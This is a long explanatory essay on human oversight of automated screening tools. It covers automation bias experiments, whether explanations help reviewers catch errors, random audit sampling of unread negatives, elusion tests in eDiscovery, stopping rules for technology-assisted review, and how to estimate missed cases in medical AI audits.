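Over-reliance means following the tool's verdict when it is wrong, which includes missing a positive case because the tool did not flag it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) defines a closely related term, automation bias, as a tendency to accept automated recommendations without thinking. But a lack of thought only partly explains over-reliance.

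One cause is that people stop looking too soon. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls on a background that resembled breast tissue. A third of the 300 images contained a T. One group searched without help, and two other groups saw red circles around some letters. When an image contained a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one of these groups and 25% for the other. The analysis covered 163 people.

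| | No circles | Circle usually right | Circle usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Targets found when the circle was around them | – | 89% | 84% |
| Targets found when the circle was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |

The reliable circles helped overall and did not consistently change the number of false alarms. But when a reliable circle was in the wrong place, people found only 42% of the targets, far fewer than people who had no help. The unreliable circles did not cause this drop, presumably because people learned to keep searching.

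We can apply these rates to the running example, although they come from scans and contracts and our cases are letters. A reviewer who reads all 1,100 cases without the tool's verdicts would find 63% of the 50 positive cases, or about 32, including three of the five that the tool missed. With the verdicts, she would find about 40 of the 45 flagged cases but only two of the five missed ones. Her total would rise from 32 to 42, but she would be a third less likely to catch a case the tool missed.

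The comparison is imperfect because Moher and colleagues tested misplaced circles, not cases the tool had left unmarked. Their results apply most directly to a scan where the tool has marked something harmless while a tumour is visible elsewhere.

Some reliance on the tool is also sensible. In the running example, 45% of flagged cases are positive, compared with 0.5% of unflagged cases. A reviewer who knows the verdict and wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore demand much more evidence before calling an unflagged case positive. With a d′ of 1.4, her best criterion is about 0.1 for flagged cases and 3.8 for unflagged ones. At 3.8, she would catch almost none of the tool's errors among the unflagged cases.

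This reason to defer to a tool grows stronger as the tool becomes more accurate. Seeing the verdict can therefore help the reviewer judge cases better overall while making her less likely to catch the tool's errors. An organisation that asks her to read the negative results wants her to check the tool, so showing her the verdict first works against that purpose.

#### Warnings and responsibility

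People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Kupfer and colleagues tested two remedies on 93 people, mostly students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant. The researchers had built three mistakes into the ratings for each job. Some participants read a warning that similar systems make errors. Others read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it.

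People who had read the warning opened about 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, compared with 8 in the group with only basic instructions, but they did not choose significantly better applicants in either task. They averaged 4.4 correct choices out of five both times, while the group without a warning averaged 4.1 and then 4.5. People who had read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices.

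A general warning may make people feel careful without helping them find the mistakes, and a more specific one may work better. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied less on a detection aid when the researchers described it as less accurate. So it matters how a vendor describes the example tool. A reviewer has more reason to keep looking after hearing that the tool misses one positive case in ten than after hearing that 99.5% of its negative results are correct.

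#### Reliance over months of use

Most experiments last less than an hour, but a reviewer may use the same tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. They propose measuring the immediate effect of first getting help separately from the habituation effect, which is the further change after repeated use. The overall effect is the sum of the two. For example, showing a verdict might at first raise the share of correct decisions by four percentage points, then lower it by six as people check less. A short trial would measure only the initial gain, so the verdict would seem worth showing despite an overall loss of two points.

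Reliance can also fall with use. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes became sceptical of it. They also want researchers to measure how people perform after losing access to the tool, in case using it has weakened some of their own skill. They suggest measuring all of this with a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times.

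### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

A reviewer cannot be influenced by a verdict she has not seen, so in the standard way of using CAD, the radiologist reads the mammogram without marks, then turns them on and looks again before she decides. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier laboratory study by Kunar in which people detected cancers better this way than when the marks were shown from the start. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial also read the images before they could turn on the AI system's marks.

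Showing the tool's output only after the reviewer has examined the case does not solve every problem. Radiologists were supposed to use computer-aided detection this way in ordinary practice too, yet Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from it. Some may have turned on the marks before they had finished looking. Those who waited could still change a correct answer after seeing that the tool disagreed. A second look also takes time, which matters when the first takes only two minutes.

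If the organisation records the reviewer's judgement before she sees the tool's, it can identify disagreements even if she later defers to the tool. When she calls a case positive and the tool calls it negative, a colleague can look at the case before anyone dismisses it. Patterson and Kunar describe a similar arrangement for breast screening, in which another person settles any disagreement between the AI system and the first radiologist.

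Who reads the unflagged cases also matters. Goldenberg and Peled suggested that experienced readers should verify the cases a tool flags and that less experienced staff could read the rest. Patterson and Kunar object that less experienced readers may depend more on the tool, so in cancer screening they would be more likely to miss cancers it failed to flag.

A list that contains only negative results reveals the verdict even without labels. To hide it, the designer could mix the 100 flagged cases with the 100 highest-scoring negatives and show all 200 unlabeled. If four of the five false negatives are among those negatives, as assumed earlier, 49 of the 200 cases would be positive. Prevalence in the reviewer's list would be about 25% instead of 4%, which should make her more willing to call the four missed cases positive. She would read no more cases than before, and she could still see the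 verdict after her first answer. The experiments described here did not test this arrangement, and it would suit a weekly batch of documents better than urgent scans, which someone has to read in order of risk.

### Explanations and visible features

Designers often add an explanation to the tool's verdict to help the reviewer notice the tool's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this works. In the study, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway.

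The model's prediction for a given apartment was the same for almost everyone, but its presentation varied. Some people saw a model that used two of the eight facts, and others saw one that used all eight. Half of the people with a model could see its formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom, while the rest saw only its prediction. Another group had no model.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. On ordinary apartments, though, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

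The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and nothing for bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula showed the cause of the mistake, yet people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. This happened whether the formula used two facts or eight.

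The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model priced it most accurately, and people who saw the formula did worse than those who saw only the prediction. But the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, so the evidence from this apartment is weaker.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, and the main results were the same. People who saw the formula with all eight facts made larger errors on ordinary apartments than the other people who had a model. This happened in both experiments, but the researchers noticed it only when they went back over the data, so it is less certain than the results they had set out to test.

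#### Overload or trust

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is why a formula makes a mistake harder to notice. People busy with numbers and multiplication may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. Another possibility is that people trust a model more when they can see how it works.

Two further experiments support the overload explanation. In one, about 1,000 people priced all of the apartments before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates. Those who could see the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people in the first two experiments. This supports asking for the reviewer's judgement first, though the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the order of the apartments.

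In the last experiment, some people saw a note that pointed out an apartment's unusual combination of rooms. With the note, the difference between people who could see the formula and those who could not almost disappeared. The numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen, so the note added no new facts and only drew attention to the two numbers that mattered. But the note could also have reduced people's trust in the model, so the result does not rule out the other explanation.

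The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of property, and most of the evidence about large mistakes comes from one invented apartment. A professional valuer would probably notice that apartment's bathrooms. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume that a reviewer who can see how a tool works will notice its mistakes.

### Information that conflicts with experience

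An explanation may also affect people differently depending on what they already know. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people what a new student should do to avoid gaining weight: take a walk every weekend, eat a healthy diet, spend less time with friends, or watch less television. Without further information, 88.8% chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. The share fell to 82.7% among people who read a short text on what causes weight gain, and to 80.1% among those who saw the same information as a diagram with arrows.

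The researchers then asked about a man with type 2 diabetes who was going out for fast food. Among participants without diabetes, who were the majority, a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. When the researchers repeated both experiments with new participants, the diagram again improved answers to the diabetes question and worsened answers to the weight question. It also made people more confident about diabetes and less confident about weight.

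Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that most people already have their own ideas about weight and struggle to combine them with a diagram, whereas people who know little about diabetes simply accept what the diagram shows. If so, extra information could help a new reviewer more than an experienced one.

The study is often cited for the more striking claim that the diagram made people with diabetes answer less accurately. Reynolds (2020), in *Having too much information can lead us to make worse decisions*, reports that their accuracy dropped to 50%, but not how few of them there were. Without the diagram, 8 of 13 people with diabetes answered correctly, and with it, 5 of 10 did. The difference was far from statistically significant.

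The result for weight is much firmer, but it depends on what counts as a correct answer. The extra information listed exercise among the causes of weight change, and people who saw it were more likely to choose the weekly walk. They may have taken the information seriously but disagreed with the researchers about how much each cause mattered. Zheng and colleagues also assumed that people had experience of managing their weight, but people can have opinions about diets without being experts. The study therefore gives a reason to test explanations on experienced reviewers, but it does not show that explanations harm them.

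### Irrelevant facts and the dilution effect

Extra facts can weaken a judgement even when they don't contradict the other evidence. In 1981, the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley described the dilution effect. When people use an informative fact to predict something about a person, adding irrelevant facts makes their predictions less extreme, as if the informative fact had become weaker.

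According to probability theory, an irrelevant fact should not change a reviewer's estimate. Suppose she is reading one of the hundred highest-scoring negatives, which has a 4% chance of being positive. She notices a sign that is ten times as common in positive cases as in negative ones. This raises the odds from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of about 29%. She then reads four more facts, each equally common in both kinds of case. Each one multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability should stay at about 29%.

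If she instead averages the strength of all five facts, she greatly underestimates the evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the usual one for combining evidence, averaging raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.6, which gives a probability of about 6%. People probably don't average this strictly, but the example shows why a strong sign can lose its effect among forty data fields.

Nisbett and his colleagues explained dilution by similarity. People judge how closely someone resembles a typical member of a group, and each irrelevant detail weakens the resemblance. Another explanation is that people expect others to tell them only what matters, so they look for meaning in every fact. That expectation is reasonable in conversation, but it can mislead a reviewer whose screen shows every field in the database.

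For the five false negatives, dilution would usually lead to more misses, because the reviewer would take a telling sign less seriously. It could also prevent some false alarms when a single suspicious sign turns out to be harmless, but designers have better ways to reduce false alarms than diluting the evidence.

### The case for showing more

Kupfer and colleagues conclude that recruiters should see more detailed data about applicants. In their experiment, half of the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, such as a percentage, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The researchers were concerned that a single score would encourage people to accept the ranking without opening the applicants' files.

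The results in *Check the box!* don't support the recommendation. People with three ratings chose an average of 4.28 correct applicants out of five in the first task and 4.43 in the second, compared with 4.17 and 4.26 for people with one score. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups also did about the same amount of checking, except that people with three ratings spent longer on the first screen, where the mistakes were not visible. With only 93 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

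People who spent more time in the applicants' files and opened more pages chose more of the right applicants, perhaps because they found the dashboard's mistakes or perhaps because they were more careful in general. Separate ratings may not have helped because they can repeat those mistakes. For example, the dashboard underrated one applicant because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". A separate rating for education would also be too low, but anyone who saw the title and knew what it meant could spot the mistake.

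Quan and Chin compared a summary with a more literal record. In their main study, 54 people chose between two options by revealing facts about them one at a time, losing a few points for each fact. One group had no help. The others took notes and could ask a language-model assistant to summarize the notes, either as the general meaning (gist) or with the details preserved (verbatim).

People with an assistant chose the better option more often than people without one, but accuracy was about the same overall with gist and verbatim summaries. When the important facts came in random order, people did better with the gist. People given verbatim summaries compared the options systematically early in their search in 31% of tasks, compared with 11% for people given the gist. The test for this difference treated each task as if it came from a different person, although everyone did three, so it probably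 overstates the evidence. Quan and Chin also suggest that the gist helped people stop at the right time, but the differences in stopping were small and not significant.

These findings give some support for showing a short summary when information arrives in no useful order, and fuller detail when the reviewer has to compare items point by point. They apply less to someone reviewing negative results, who judges one case at a time and is looking for a rare error that a summary might leave out. If the tool that made the error also writes the summary, it may omit the detail that would reveal the error.

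Another option is to let reviewers choose how much explanation to see. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports experiments for the US intelligence community in which experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable. They were also more accurate when they had this choice, whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI system less. People said they relied more on advice that came with more explanation, but their decisions did not show this. The benefit of choice may therefore come from greater engagement with the task rather than from the explanation itself.

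### When an extra item earns its place

The rule for deciding which cases to read also works for items on the screen. An item is worth showing on every case when

p × Δh × B > t + (1 − p) × Δf × a

As before, p is the chance that the case is positive, B the benefit of a catch and a the loss from a false alarm. The new terms are t, the time the item takes to read; Δh, the change in the reviewer's chance of catching a positive case when she sees the item; and Δf, the change in her chance of raising a false alarm on a negative one. Either change can be negative. A formula that distracts the reviewer from an obvious oddity has a negative Δh, so even if it took no time to read, it would be worth showing only if it prevented enough false alarms.

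Suppose an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and does not change the number of false alarms, and a catch is worth ten hours of work. To justify the reading time, the explanation has to raise the reviewer's chance of catching an error by about 1.4 percentage points on the hundred highest-scoring negatives, where 4% of cases are actually positive, and by about 11 points on the full list of negatives, where 0.5% are. An item can therefore be worth showing beside cases on a shortlist but not on the full list.

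The most useful items to show are probably those that help the reviewer see what the tool got wrong. A note that page two of a contract failed to load, or that a scan is unlike those the tool was trained on, points her to a likely cause of error. So does information the tool never had, such as last year's scan. A confidence score or a list of the features that influenced the verdict mostly reflects the tool's own reasoning, which may contain the same mistake. Notes about possible errors have to be rare, however, because reviewers would ignore a warning that appeared on every case.

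The value of showing an item also depends on whether the reviewer would have found it anyway or already knows it. Placing last year's scan beside the new one saves time for a reviewer who always opens it, even if she catches no more errors. But telling her that large tumours are worrying wastes her time if she already knows that.

An item can save more time than it takes to read by preventing false alarms. If last year's scan shows that a suspicious spot has not changed, the reviewer doesn't need to flag the case. Reducing her false alarms from 20% to 15% of the negative cases would save about half a minute of follow-up per case, more than the 20 seconds it takes to read either list.

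## Checking the results that nobody reads

Most negative results go unread, however carefully a designer chooses the cases and lays out the screen. In the running example, the reviewer reads the 100 highest-scoring negatives, and the fifth false negative is somewhere among the other 900. To find out how many errors remain there, the organisation needs an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random from the unread results.

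Reading further down the ranking does not show how many errors remain in the unread cases. Suppose a reviewer reads the top hundred of 1,000 cases and finds four errors. The other 900 could contain no errors, or thirty that the tool scored very low, and the top hundred would look the same. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove more generally, in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, that labeling the cases a filter lets through, even all of them, cannot guarantee any useful limit on how much it missed. A random sample of the unread cases can, because each has the same chance of selection, including those the tool was most confident about.

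### How much a clean sample proves

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose nobody has read any of the 1,000 negative results yet. If K of N results are wrong and an auditor draws n of them at random, the hypergeometric formula gives the chance that she draws no errors:

P(no errors) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cases from a. With five errors in 1,000 cases, the formula gives a 59% chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them.

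If the auditor finds no errors, she can use the same formula in reverse to calculate how many errors the list could hold before a clean sample became less than 5% likely. The last two columns below give that number and the recall it implies, given the 45 positive cases the tool flagged.

| Sample size | Chance of including at least one of the five errors | Most errors a clean sample leaves possible (95% confidence) | Lowest recall this allows |
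|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 28 | 62% |
| 200 | 67% | 13 | 78% |
| 300 | 83% | 8 | 85% |
| 450 | 95% | 4 | 92% |
| 600 | 99% | 3 | 94% |

If an auditor checks a sample of 100 results and finds no false negatives, the tool may still miss more than a third of all positive cases. Checking 300 results takes ten hours at two minutes each, and even if the auditor finds no false negatives among them, eight could remain undetected.

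Under the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, and the 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 cases sampled from a list of 1,000 are all clean, the rule gives a limit of 1%, or ten errors in the list. The exact limit is eight, because the rule assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. When it isn't, the rule sets the limit too high, which is the safer mistake.

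The upper limit an audit can put on the error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the length of the list. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error among the example's 1,000 negatives, an auditor needs to check 450 cases. With 100,000 negatives and the same error rate, she needs about 600. Small organisations therefore have to check a much larger share of their negatives than large ones do. A small clinic can pool its samples over time. If it audits 50 negatives a week and finds no errors in twelve weeks, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, provided that neither the tool nor the mix of patients has changed.

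Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that no other scheme can do much better. When N unread cases contain no errors, any valid audit has to label a number of cases roughly proportional to N/m to certify that fewer than m errors remain, even if the auditor chooses each case based on the results of earlier ones.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

The table's figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error she draws. If she catches only 70%, as the radiologists in the clinic did, she would find an error in a sample of 450 about 85% of the time instead of 95%. She would need about 640 cases to get back to 95%. If she found no errors in a sample of 300, there could still be up to 12 false negatives, so recall could be as low as 79%.

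False alarms distort the result even more. An auditor who wrongly flags 20% of true negatives will flag about 60 cases in a sample of 300 that contains, on average, only 1.5 real errors. If the organisation counted every flag as an error, it would estimate the false omission rate at about 20%, forty times the real figure. Someone has to check each flagged case by a better method than hers before counting it as an error.

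An auditor who reads only negative results also tends to become strict, so it helps to mix flagged cases into the sample. The organisation can then use her answers on the negative cases alone to estimate how many errors remain.

### The elusion test

Lawyers routinely audit unread results. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that are responsive, meaning relevant to the other side's requests. To search millions of documents, legal teams use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents. When a team believes it has finished, it draws a random sample from the documents it does not intend to hand over, known as the null set or discard pile. Lawyers read the sample, and the share that is responsive is the elusion rate, the legal name for the false omission rate. If the rate is too high, the team resumes the review.

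*A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling in a case where both sides accepted this test but disagreed about two others. The plaintiffs also wanted samples of the documents coded as responsive and of those the defendants had excluded before the review began. The court refused the first because it could only reveal false positives, and the rules do not forbid a party from handing over too much. It refused the second on the condition that the defendants had sampled the excluded documents before starting the review.

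That condition matters because an elusion test covers only the pile it samples from. Suppose a team searches by keyword, runs software on the results and has lawyers read what the software selects. Sampling only the documents the software rejected would miss both the relevant documents without the keywords and those the lawyers wrongly dismissed. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, give an example in which the three steps have recalls of 70%, 80% and 75%, so the whole process finds only 42% of the relevant documents.

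ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* similarly warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already coded. The software company Relativity offers both kinds of test. According to its *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the narrower test samples only uncoded documents below the cut-off, while the broader one samples all documents and also estimates recall. Relativity recommends the broader test to users who are unsure which to choose. Near the end of a review, it takes about the same effort as the narrower test because reviewers have already coded most of the high-ranking documents in the sample. However, reusing those codes also carries over any mistakes in them.

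#### Why 2,399 documents became a habit

Many legal teams sample about 2,400 documents regardless of the case. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, trace this to early work that used 2,399 documents to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. They call the later reliance on this number an "odd fixation". One stopping rule even ends a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. The running example has fewer than half the cases this rule would require the reviewer to read.

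The sample size comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², which gives 2,401 for a very large collection and slightly less for a smaller one. The 0.25 is for the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. But a discard pile might have an elusion rate of 0.5%, and a margin of two percentage points either way would be almost useless for a rate that small. In practice, the margin is narrower when so few documents are relevant. If 12 of 2,400 documents are relevant, the 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.26% to 0.87%.

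Even this seemingly narrow range can leave recall very uncertain. Suppose the discard pile holds a million documents and the review has found 5,000 relevant ones. The sample implies that the review missed between 2,600 and 8,700, so recall lies between 36% and 66%.

A low elusion rate can therefore hide poor recall when relevant documents are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a collection in which 1% of items are relevant. An audit that limits the missed items to 0.5% of the collection guarantees a recall of only 50%. The example tool has a similar false omission rate but much higher recall because positive cases are more common.

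To measure recall to within five percentage points, a lawyer needs a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. Yang and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the documents are relevant, the lawyer would have to read about 38,500 to find that many. A sample of 385 documents in total, which is also common, would contain about four relevant ones.

#### The medicine show

Grossman and Cormack compare vendors of legal review software to the travelling medicine shows that used fake science to sell magic elixirs. They argue that vendors describe samples by their margin of error to make estimates sound more precise than they are, and that "a random sample of size 385" would be plainer. They say that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

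They also object to assessors who know how colleagues or the software coded each document. They compare such assessors to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. An auditor who knows that every document in front of her came from the discard pile has a similar cue.

Grossman and Cormack's most contentious claim is that recall is the wrong basis for ending a particular review. They want courts to ask instead whether scientific tests have shown that the method works, just as doctors prescribe an antibiotic because of past trials rather than a daily blood test. Grossman and Cormack developed some of the best-tested methods themselves, so the proposal favours their own work. It also seems to rely too heavily on past tests. Thresholds for retinal images and sepsis alerts performed differently when researchers tried them in new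 hospitals, and a review method might do the same in a new lawsuit. Checking a sample is still worthwhile if nobody would otherwise notice a major failure, even if the sample is unable to detect smaller ones.

### Deciding when to stop reading

Someone who works down a ranking has to stop somewhere, whether they are a lawyer or a researcher compiling a systematic review, which tries to gather every study on a question. Many stopping rules use only the documents already read. One common rule ends the review when recent batches contain few relevant documents. If one in fifty documents in the latest batch is relevant, the reviewer will have to read about fifty more to find the next relevant one, which may not be worth the effort.

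This makes economic sense, but it does not measure recall. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that a cruder version, stopping after a run of, say, 50 or 200 irrelevant documents, often led to low recall or saved little work.

A random sample can give a statistical guarantee that a review has found a target share of the relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proposes that a separate team first read random documents until it has a set number of relevant ones. The main team then works down the ranking without knowing which documents are in that set, and stops when it has found enough of them. To be 95% confident of having found at least 80% of all relevant documents, it has to find all 14 of a set of 14, 28 of 30, or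 380 of 457. For the smallest set, if the team had found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance of its having found all 14 would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

A small set takes less reading to collect but can lead to much more reading later. In the running example, the team would have to read about 300 random cases to collect 14 positive ones. The tool's flagged list has 90% recall, but it would contain all 14 only 18% of the time. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to read down the negative list to find the last one or two, even though the tool had already met the target. In experiments with news articles, Lewis and colleagues found that larger sets usually reduced the total amount of reviewing in the worst case. For one topic, the worst outcome with 14 relevant documents took 14 times as much reviewing as the worst with 30.

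#### Testing until the sample passes

A popular shortcut is to read until the review seems finished, then draw a sample from the unread documents and stop if it contains nothing relevant. If it does contain something relevant, the team uses the sample to train the software, reads some more and tries again. Lewis and colleagues point out that repeating the test makes it too easy to pass, because the process tends to stop when a sample happens to miss the relevant documents that remain.

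In the running example, with five errors among 1,000 negatives, a first sample of 100 is clean 59% of the time. If it isn't, the auditor corrects the errors she found and draws another 100 from the rest. She gets a clean sample within two attempts about 85% of the time, usually with four or five errors still on the list. Each sample is valid on its own, but it is misleading to report the last one as though it were the only one, so an organisation should fix the number of tests in advance and report all of them.

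#### Estimating the total from what reviewers have found

Other methods try to avoid the work of reviewing a random sample. Ecologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Bron and colleagues apply the same idea to documents, using several models in place of the two catches. They use Chao's estimator, whose basic form estimates the number of missed items as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of items caught exactly once and f₂ the number caught exactly twice. If six relevant documents were each found by only one model, and nine others by exactly two, the estimate is 36/18, or two missed documents.

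The estimate depends on its assumptions. A document that no model would ever select doesn't affect the counts, so the estimate misses it. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes another approach, which uses a classifier to estimate how many relevant documents remain in the unread part of the ranking. Yang and colleagues do this by adding up the model's probabilities for the unread documents. If the tool gave the fifth false negative a probability of 0.1%, that case adds almost nothing to the total. These methods can help the reviewer decide how far to read, but they cannot replace an audit for confident errors.

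#### Stopping when the answer is clear

Some recent stopping rules don't use recall targets. The rule in Fletcher and Stevenson's *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) ends screening when the documents read so far contain enough information for a decision. In tests on reviews of diagnostic accuracy, it greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusions stayed consistent with the full evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) goes further and bases stopping on the expected value of the decision that the documents inform.

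This makes sense when all the documents address a single question, since a tenth study that agrees with the other nine may not change the answer. It does not work for cancer screening or credit applications, where each case needs its own decision. In screening, finding enough other tumours does not help a woman whose tumour the tool missed.

### Language models as first-pass reviewers

In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool, Relativity aiR, with a conventional review of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In the conventional review, older machine-learning software ranked documents for a team of 24 people, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*. A separate expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. The language model had selected 64 of these, a recall of 88%, and the conventional review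 had selected 47, a recall of 64%. With only 73 responsive documents, the confidence intervals are wide (78% to 94% for the language model and 52% to 75% for the conventional review), but they do not overlap.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that the comparison was unfair. In the conventional review, junior lawyers had the final say on each document, but the language model's selections counted without anyone checking them. Cormack and Grossman compared the methods on equal terms:

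| Who has the final say | Recall, language model | Recall, conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97% |

The conventional software reached 97% only by selecting 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman also promote two methods of their own as equal or better, but their main point does not depend on which software is best. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive, which capped recall at about 66% however well the software performed. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted.

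The audit therefore partly measured whether two groups agreed about what "responsive" means. Experts don't fully agree with themselves either. In an earlier study that Cormack and Grossman cite, one expert judged the same documents twice. Of those he called positive at least once, he called 60% to 81% positive both times, depending on the category. When the category is vague, an organisation should decide whose judgement counts before it draws the sample. Perhaps it should also have a second person judge part of the sample, to see how much the result depends on that choice.

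A second ruling from 2026 concerned who could see the results of such an audit. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which LinkedIn let a language model make the final decision on which documents were responsive, while people checked samples of each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, but the court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. This protects companies from speculative requests, but it also requires the other side to identify a deficiency without an elusion estimate, which is one of the few things that could reveal one.

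### Three missed embolisms in 106 scans

Hospitals also audit unread results, but they don't always use the sample to estimate how many cases were missed overall. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. It flagged 93 of 5,042 scans from a London hospital trust. Two radiologists, who did not know the tool's results, read all 93 and a random 107 of the unflagged scans, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the flagged scans, 81 showed a clot. One of the unflagged scans was unusable, and 3 of the other 106 showed a clot the tool had missed.

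The researchers then assumed that every negative nobody had read was correct. This left three false negatives in the whole collection and a recall of 81 out of 84, or 96.4%. But the radiologists had read only 2.2% of the negatives, and 3 of the 106 they read were wrong. At that rate, about 140 of all 4,948 negatives would be wrong.

| | As published for all scans | Scaled up from the random sample (95% confidence interval) |
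|---|---|---|
| Clots missed | 3 | 140 (29 to 398) |
| False omission rate | 0.06% | 2.8% (0.6% to 8.0%) |
| Recall | 96.4% | 37% (17% to 74%) |
| Overall accuracy | 99.7% | 97% |

Accuracy barely changes, while recall falls by more than half. Even the most favourable end of the interval is far below the published figure.

Ambrogio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted false negatives, but they treat the error rate among the negatives they read as a worst case. For a random sample, that rate is the best available estimate of the error rate among all negatives. Partial reading biased recall instead, because the radiologists read every flagged scan but only one in 46 of the rest.

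This doesn't show that the tool is bad, because the estimate rests on only three errors, and two of those scans had features that could have hidden or imitated a clot. If one of the three was not a clot, the estimated recall rises from 37% to 46%. Missing 140 clots would also mean that 4.4% of patients had a clot, above the 1.0% to 4.0% in the other studies that Ambrogio and colleagues cite, so the true recall may well lie in the upper part of the interval. The tool also found 11 clots that the hospital's original reports had missed, which is a benefit whatever its recall. But a hospital that left the negatives unread because of the 96.4% figure would be taking a much larger risk than it knew.

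### Stratified samples and weights

The correction for the embolism study gives each sampled case a weight equal to the number of cases it represents. Each of the 106 sampled negatives represents about 47 scans, so three errors among them represent about 140. Each flagged scan has a weight of 1 because the radiologists read them all.

The same method lets a designer concentrate an audit where errors are likely without biasing the result. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the list into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. If stratum h has N_h cases and she finds x_h errors among the n_h cases she reads, then:

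estimated errors = sum over all strata of (N_h / n_h) × x_h

Suppose a reviewer can read 300 of the 1,000 negatives. She reads the 100 highest-scoring ones and a random 200 of the other 900. The top 100 contain four errors, and the other 900 contain one. To estimate the total, she counts each error in the first group as 1 and each error in the second as 4.5, because she read 200 of those 900 cases. If she recognises every error she reads, her estimate is 4 when the sample misses the fifth error, which happens 78% of the time, and 8.5 when it doesn't. Over repeated samples, her estimates average five, the true total. If she treated the 300 cases as a simple random sample instead, finding four errors would lead her to estimate about 13 in the full list.

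Stratifying also makes the estimate steadier, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 errors, compared with 3.4 for a simple random sample of 300. The auditor also finds at least four errors that the organisation can correct, while the simple random sample would contain only 1.5 on average.

The drawback is that the low-scoring group gets fewer readings than if she spent all her time there. If she finds no errors in the 200, up to 11 could remain among the 900. Cutting that part of the sample further would save time but make the estimate unreliable. With only 20 cases from the 900, each would have a weight of 45, so the estimate would usually miss confident errors and occasionally greatly exaggerate them.

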